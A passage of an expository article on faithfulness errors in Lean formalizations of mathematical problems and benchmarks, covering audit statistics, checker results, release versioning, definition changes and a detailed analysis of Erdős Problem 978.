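| Syntactic | 9 | 3.1% |
| Mathematical | 1 | 0.3% |

In 252 cases (87%) the English source was sound and the mistake arose in translation, usually because the Lean text changed part of the statement (misrepresentation) or the writer overlooked how Lean represents something (semantic). The one mathematical error appears to be the missing upper bound in Problem 728, the only example the paper gives of that type. Some classifications are a matter of judgement. For example, the paper lists the missing word "induced" in Problem 128 under implicit conventions but says it might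 also be a reporting error.

The count of 291 includes only faults that somebody found and fixed, not those still in the repository. It also differs from the number of statements affected, because Problem 128 alone needed four pull requests, while one correction to a shared definition can repair many statements. Dividing 291 by the repository's 7,559 statements gives 3.8%, but for these reasons that figure doesn't measure the share of statements that are wrong. A rapid rise in the count next year could come from careless contributors or better reviewers.

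### An audit of 100 statements

A random sample gives a better estimate of the error rate. For its first benchmark release, Google DeepMind drew 100 statements at random from those in the repository not marked as open: 50 solved research problems, 34 tests, 9 API statements and 7 textbook facts. After the release, the team checked all 100 using corrections already made in the repository, manual checks and language models, and found that 14 were unfaithful.

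| Finding | Statements | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning slightly different, problem at least as hard | 7 | 3.4% to 13.7% |
| Unprovable as stated | 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| Weaker than intended | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| All unfaithful statements | 14 | 8.5% to 22.1% |

*Formal Conjectures* does not give the intervals. They come from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. If a share p of n sampled statements is faulty, the limits are

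(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For p = 0.14 and n = 100 this is (0.159 ± 0.071)/1.038.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for faults the checkers missed, so the paper calls 14% a lower bound. If the checkers caught four out of five faulty statements, the best estimate would be 17.5%.

These faults have little effect on benchmark scores, the paper's main concern. The four unprovable statements limit any system's score to 96%, and at most two of the three weaker ones have a trivial shortcut. The best system tested, Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean tools, proved 68%. But all 14 faulty statements, including the seven that remained respectable problems, matter to someone who wants to know whether a proof settles the intended problem.

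A prover can also miss errors like those in the four unprovable statements. Such statements are normally false, so they should have disproofs. A standalone version of AlphaProof attempted each of the 100 statements ten times at each of two search sizes and disproved none. Unlike the full system, this version did not first train itself on variants of each problem.

### Whether the rate applies to open problems

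The sample contains no open problems, and there are reasons to expect a higher error rate among them. Contributors have proved 98% of the repository's tests and API statements, and a false statement cannot be proved. If none of the 43 tests and API statements in the sample of 100 was faulty, the 14 faults would be 25% of the other 57. The Lean text of a solved problem can also be compared with a published theorem, but the source for an open problem may be one loosely worded sentence, as with "density" in Problem 741.

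On the other hand, open problems attract more attention. Any reported result on one leads to a manual inspection, and many people have tried the well-known ones. Contributors may also take less care over a solved variant they add to a file as an extra.

The first set of reasons seems stronger, but it doesn't give a number. If the 14% applied to the repository's 1,642 open statements, about 230 of them would be unfaithful, with an interval of about 140 to 360.

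A matching random sample of 100 open statements exists, but the paper reports no audit of its faithfulness. It does report that three of the 100 problems were wrongly labeled open, because the literature already had answers to them. Google DeepMind has since released a second set of 100 open statements, chosen partly because the team is confident that they are formalized correctly. A low error rate in that set would therefore reveal little about the rest of the repository.

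### Other Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks to look for known hazards, such as a division a/b where Lean cannot easily prove that b is not 0. The checkers produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced a certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other.

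| Benchmark version | Problems | Warnings | Certified faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected by hand | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, Yang's version of November 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, Yang's later version | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

These are not error rates either, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution against reading them that way. One problem can trigger several warnings, and the total of 4,833 counts many problems more than once because the versions overlap. Some warnings are also false alarms, including 13 of the 55 ProverBench warnings that the team labelled by hand. The two miniF2F rows show that warning counts can mislead, since the later version has more warnings but fewer than half as many certified faults.

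Some of the certified faults do not concern what a statement means. In ProverBench, 199 of them are axioms declared in the problem files. These axioms are a problem because a solver can cite them instead of proving anything, but the theorems beside them may be faithful.

The checkers also cannot compare a Lean statement with its English source, so a well-formed statement of the wrong problem passes their checks. For these reasons, the 14% figure from Formal Conjectures is not evidence that its statements are worse than FormalMATH's, where the number of certified faults is 2.5% of the number of problems.

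Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that corrections change benchmark results. They repaired by hand 20 statements that had certified faults. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, which were impossible, but solved three and two of the repaired statements, respectively. Repairing ProofNet's weakened statements lowered the pass rates instead.

### Faults in definitions and in theorem lines

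None of these counts separates faults in supporting definitions from faults in theorem lines. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' "domain and definition" category covers wrong number types and wrongly chosen library concepts wherever they occur, including in the theorem line.

*Formal Conjectures* prints a small sample of nine corrections as examples, not counting a missing hypothesis fixed in pull request 4607.

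| Location of the fault | Examples | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting definition | `HasOddCoeffs`, `HasPolynomialGrowth` | Semantic |
| Both | Problem 274 | Semantic |
| Theorem line | Problems 1054, 944, 128, 918 and 728, and Problem 58 on Ben Green's list | All the other types |

Three of the paper's nine examples involve a supporting definition, and those three are its only semantic examples. They aren't good evidence that many of the 103 semantic corrections were to definitions, because the paper picked its examples to illustrate the types of correction. Even a random sample of nine would give a range of 12% to 65% for the share of corrections that involve a supporting definition. The link between supporting definitions and semantic errors doesn't always hold either. `BatemanHornConstant` was wrong because it lacked the product of the degrees, which is unrelated to how Lean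 represents numbers.

The error in Problem 480, which an AI proof exposed, was in the theorem line. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the line had `m ≠ 0` where it needed `n ≠ 0`. Their explanation fits a version of the line with the correct term `x m`, because that version has to exclude n = 0.

One CombiBench problem starts with 997 points in the plane, with the midpoint of every pair coloured red. The task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that the first Lean version was false because it did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one red point.

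The corrected code adds that requirement to the theorem line and also changes the definition `red_points`. The old definition paired each point with itself, so every original point counted as a red midpoint. For distinct points, the minimum under that definition is 1,993, so the claim was slightly too weak. If someone had repaired only the theorem line, the statement would have been true and almost as hard as the original, and a solver would have had little reason to suspect the definition.

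### Frozen releases

When the maintainers of Formal Conjectures accept a correction, it goes into the current version of the repository, but they never alter existing benchmark releases. A release has a name such as `bench-v1-lean4.27.0`, in which `v1` identifies the set of problems and `lean4.27.0` gives the version of Lean. The known errors in `bench-v1` therefore remain, and their corrections go into `bench-v2`.

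Leaving each release unchanged is sensible for comparing AI systems, since two systems tested six months apart should be tested on the same statements. But someone who downloads an old release gets faults that the maintainers already know about. The 100 audited problems stay in their set from one release to the next, but their wording can change, so anyone reporting a score needs to name both the set and the release.

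If a system proves a faulty statement and the maintainers then correct it, the proof is still valid for the old statement. Whether it also proves the corrected statement depends on how the two are related. For example, the old `HasPolynomialGrowth` accepted only finite groups, all of which also satisfy the corrected definition. A theorem that all groups of some kind have polynomial growth in the old sense therefore still holds in the new sense. But proving a result for all groups with polynomial growth in the old sense does not prove the corrected version, because the corrected definition covers many more groups.

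A theorem's name does not identify a specific version of its statement. `erdos_274` kept its name when its quantifier and its definition of a covering changed. *Formal Conjectures* suggests citing a statement by its file name and commit hash, the code that identifies one exact state of the repository.

### Corrections to shared definitions

Correcting a definition changes the meaning of every statement that uses it. Google DeepMind's repair of the Bateman–Horn file changed the meaning of a theorem in the same file as the definitions, but a change to one of the 251 shared files can alter conjectures in files that the person making the correction never opens.

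When a definition changes, Lean rechecks every proof that depends on it and reports an error for any that no longer works. But an open conjecture has `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean accepts `sorry` for any statement. Lean therefore flags affected tests but not affected conjectures, which somebody has to find and reread.

Copies outside the repository need correcting separately. Epoch AI's published test of AI systems uses statements of 48 Erdős problems copied from Formal Conjectures, and a later correction in the repository changes the test only if someone copies it over.

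In August 2026, in a public discussion, a member of a mailing list for integer sequences pointed out that a claimed disproof of a conjecture about sequence A379240 was certainly wrong because an AI had confused sequence A376418 with A129251 (Adamczewski, 2026, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*). Adamczewski, who had reused the machine-written Lean statements without checking them, agreed that people should check such results by hand.

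Someone who knew the sequences caught the confusion, but the discussion does not establish whether it was in the Lean file or in the model's argument. The Lean file is more likely, since the kernel would not accept a proof that swapped one defined sequence for another. If so, an announced AI result failed because of a wrong supporting definition, a kind of failure not found in the better-known Erdős cases.

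### Library updates

A statement's meaning can also change when Mathlib's definitions change, even if nobody edits the file. Reservoir, Lean's package index, listed 23 versions of Formal Conjectures in November 2026, each tied to a version of Lean. Five of them, for Lean 4.28 to 4.32, appeared on one day in July. *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges that updates can alter what a statement means and that new Mathlib theorems can make a problem easier. Tying a release to the Lean version in its name prevents these changes within that release. The releases `bench-v1-lean4.27.0` and `bench-v1-lean4.29.0` contain the same problem text but use different versions of Mathlib.

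Maintainers are also tempted to replace old handmade definitions when a library adds its own. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from ProofNet, an exercise from Walter Rudin's analysis textbook. The exercise is to prove that any closed subset of a separable metric space consists of a perfect set (a closed set with no isolated points) and at most countably many other points. Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set when ProofNet appeared, so the Lean version described one as a closed set equal to its set of cluster points. A later version uses Mathlib's `Perfect`.

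Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the two versions as interchangeable on paper, but in Lean someone has to prove that they agree. That proof could fail because Mathlib's `ClusterPt`, applied to a set, holds at every point of that set, including isolated ones. If the old version relied on it, every closed set would count as perfect, and the exercise could be solved in one line by taking the whole set as the perfect part and the empty set as the countable part. Switching to `Perfect` would then have corrected a serious fault, even though it looked like routine maintenance.

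### How Problem 978 changed

Sometimes the Lean file leads to a correction in the published problem, rather than the reverse. Problem 978 is about how often the values of a polynomial avoid large repeated factors. A number is m-th-power-free if no m-th power greater than 1 divides it. For example, 24 = 2³ · 3 is fourth-power-free but not cube-free.

Let f be a polynomial of degree k ≥ 3 with integer coefficients that does not factor. Erdős (1953) proved in *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials* that f(n) is (k − 1)-th-power-free for infinitely many n, unless k is a power of 2 and 2ᵏ⁻¹ divides f(n) for every n. The exception is limited to powers of 2 because, if the coefficients have no common factor, any fixed divisor of f (a number that divides f(n) for every n) must divide k!. The exponent of 2 in k! is k minus the number of 1s in the binary form of k, so 2ᵏ⁻¹ divides k! only when k is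 a power of 2.

*Problem #978*, a copy of the Erdős Problems entry from January 2026, simply excludes every degree that is a power of 2. It then asks whether f(n) is (k − 2)-th-power-free for infinitely many n. With the smaller exponent, the old exclusion no longer covers all the bad cases:

- For k = 3, f(n) would have to be first-power-free, which means 1 or −1. A cubic polynomial takes those values at most six times.
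- 2ᵏ⁻² divides k! whenever the binary form of k has at most two 1s, as for k = 5, 6, 9 and 10. An example with k = 5 is f(x) = x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) + 8. It does not factor, even modulo 3. Any five consecutive integers have a product divisible by 8, so 8 = 2³ divides every value, and f(n) is never cube-free.

The literal answer to the question was therefore no, for reasons unrelated to the difficulty Erdős had in mind.

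The first Lean version, in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, added the condition that no prime power pᵏ⁻¹ divides every value of the polynomial, but it still allowed k = 3. A later version requires k > 3 but keeps the exponent k − 1 in the condition, although the question concerns (k − 2)-th powers. The polynomial above satisfies this condition because f(0) = 8 is not divisible by 2⁴. The later statement is therefore also false, even though its answer slot contains "True".

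The same exponent also makes the Lean statement of a solved result in the file false. A 2011 theorem shows that the answer is yes for degree 9 and above, but the Lean version fails at degree 9 and so cannot be proved. The product x(x − 1)⋯(x − 8) is always divisible by 2⁷ when x is an integer. Adding a suitable odd multiple of 128 gives a polynomial that does not factor, but its values are still divisible by 2⁷, so they are never seventh-power-free.

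The attempts to state the problem in Lean still helped the published version, which now includes extra hypotheses according to *Formal Conjectures*. In the Lean file, lowering the exponent in the condition to k − 2 would exclude these examples and remove any need for a separate exclusion of degrees that are powers of 2. The website's entry includes, as a particular case, the question of whether n⁴ + 2 is squarefree infinitely often, which Erdős said in 1953 he could not answer. This polynomial has degree 4, so the old exclusion ruled out the problem's own example. The lower exponent would allow it, since the values at n = 0 and n = 1 are 2 and 3, which have no common factor.
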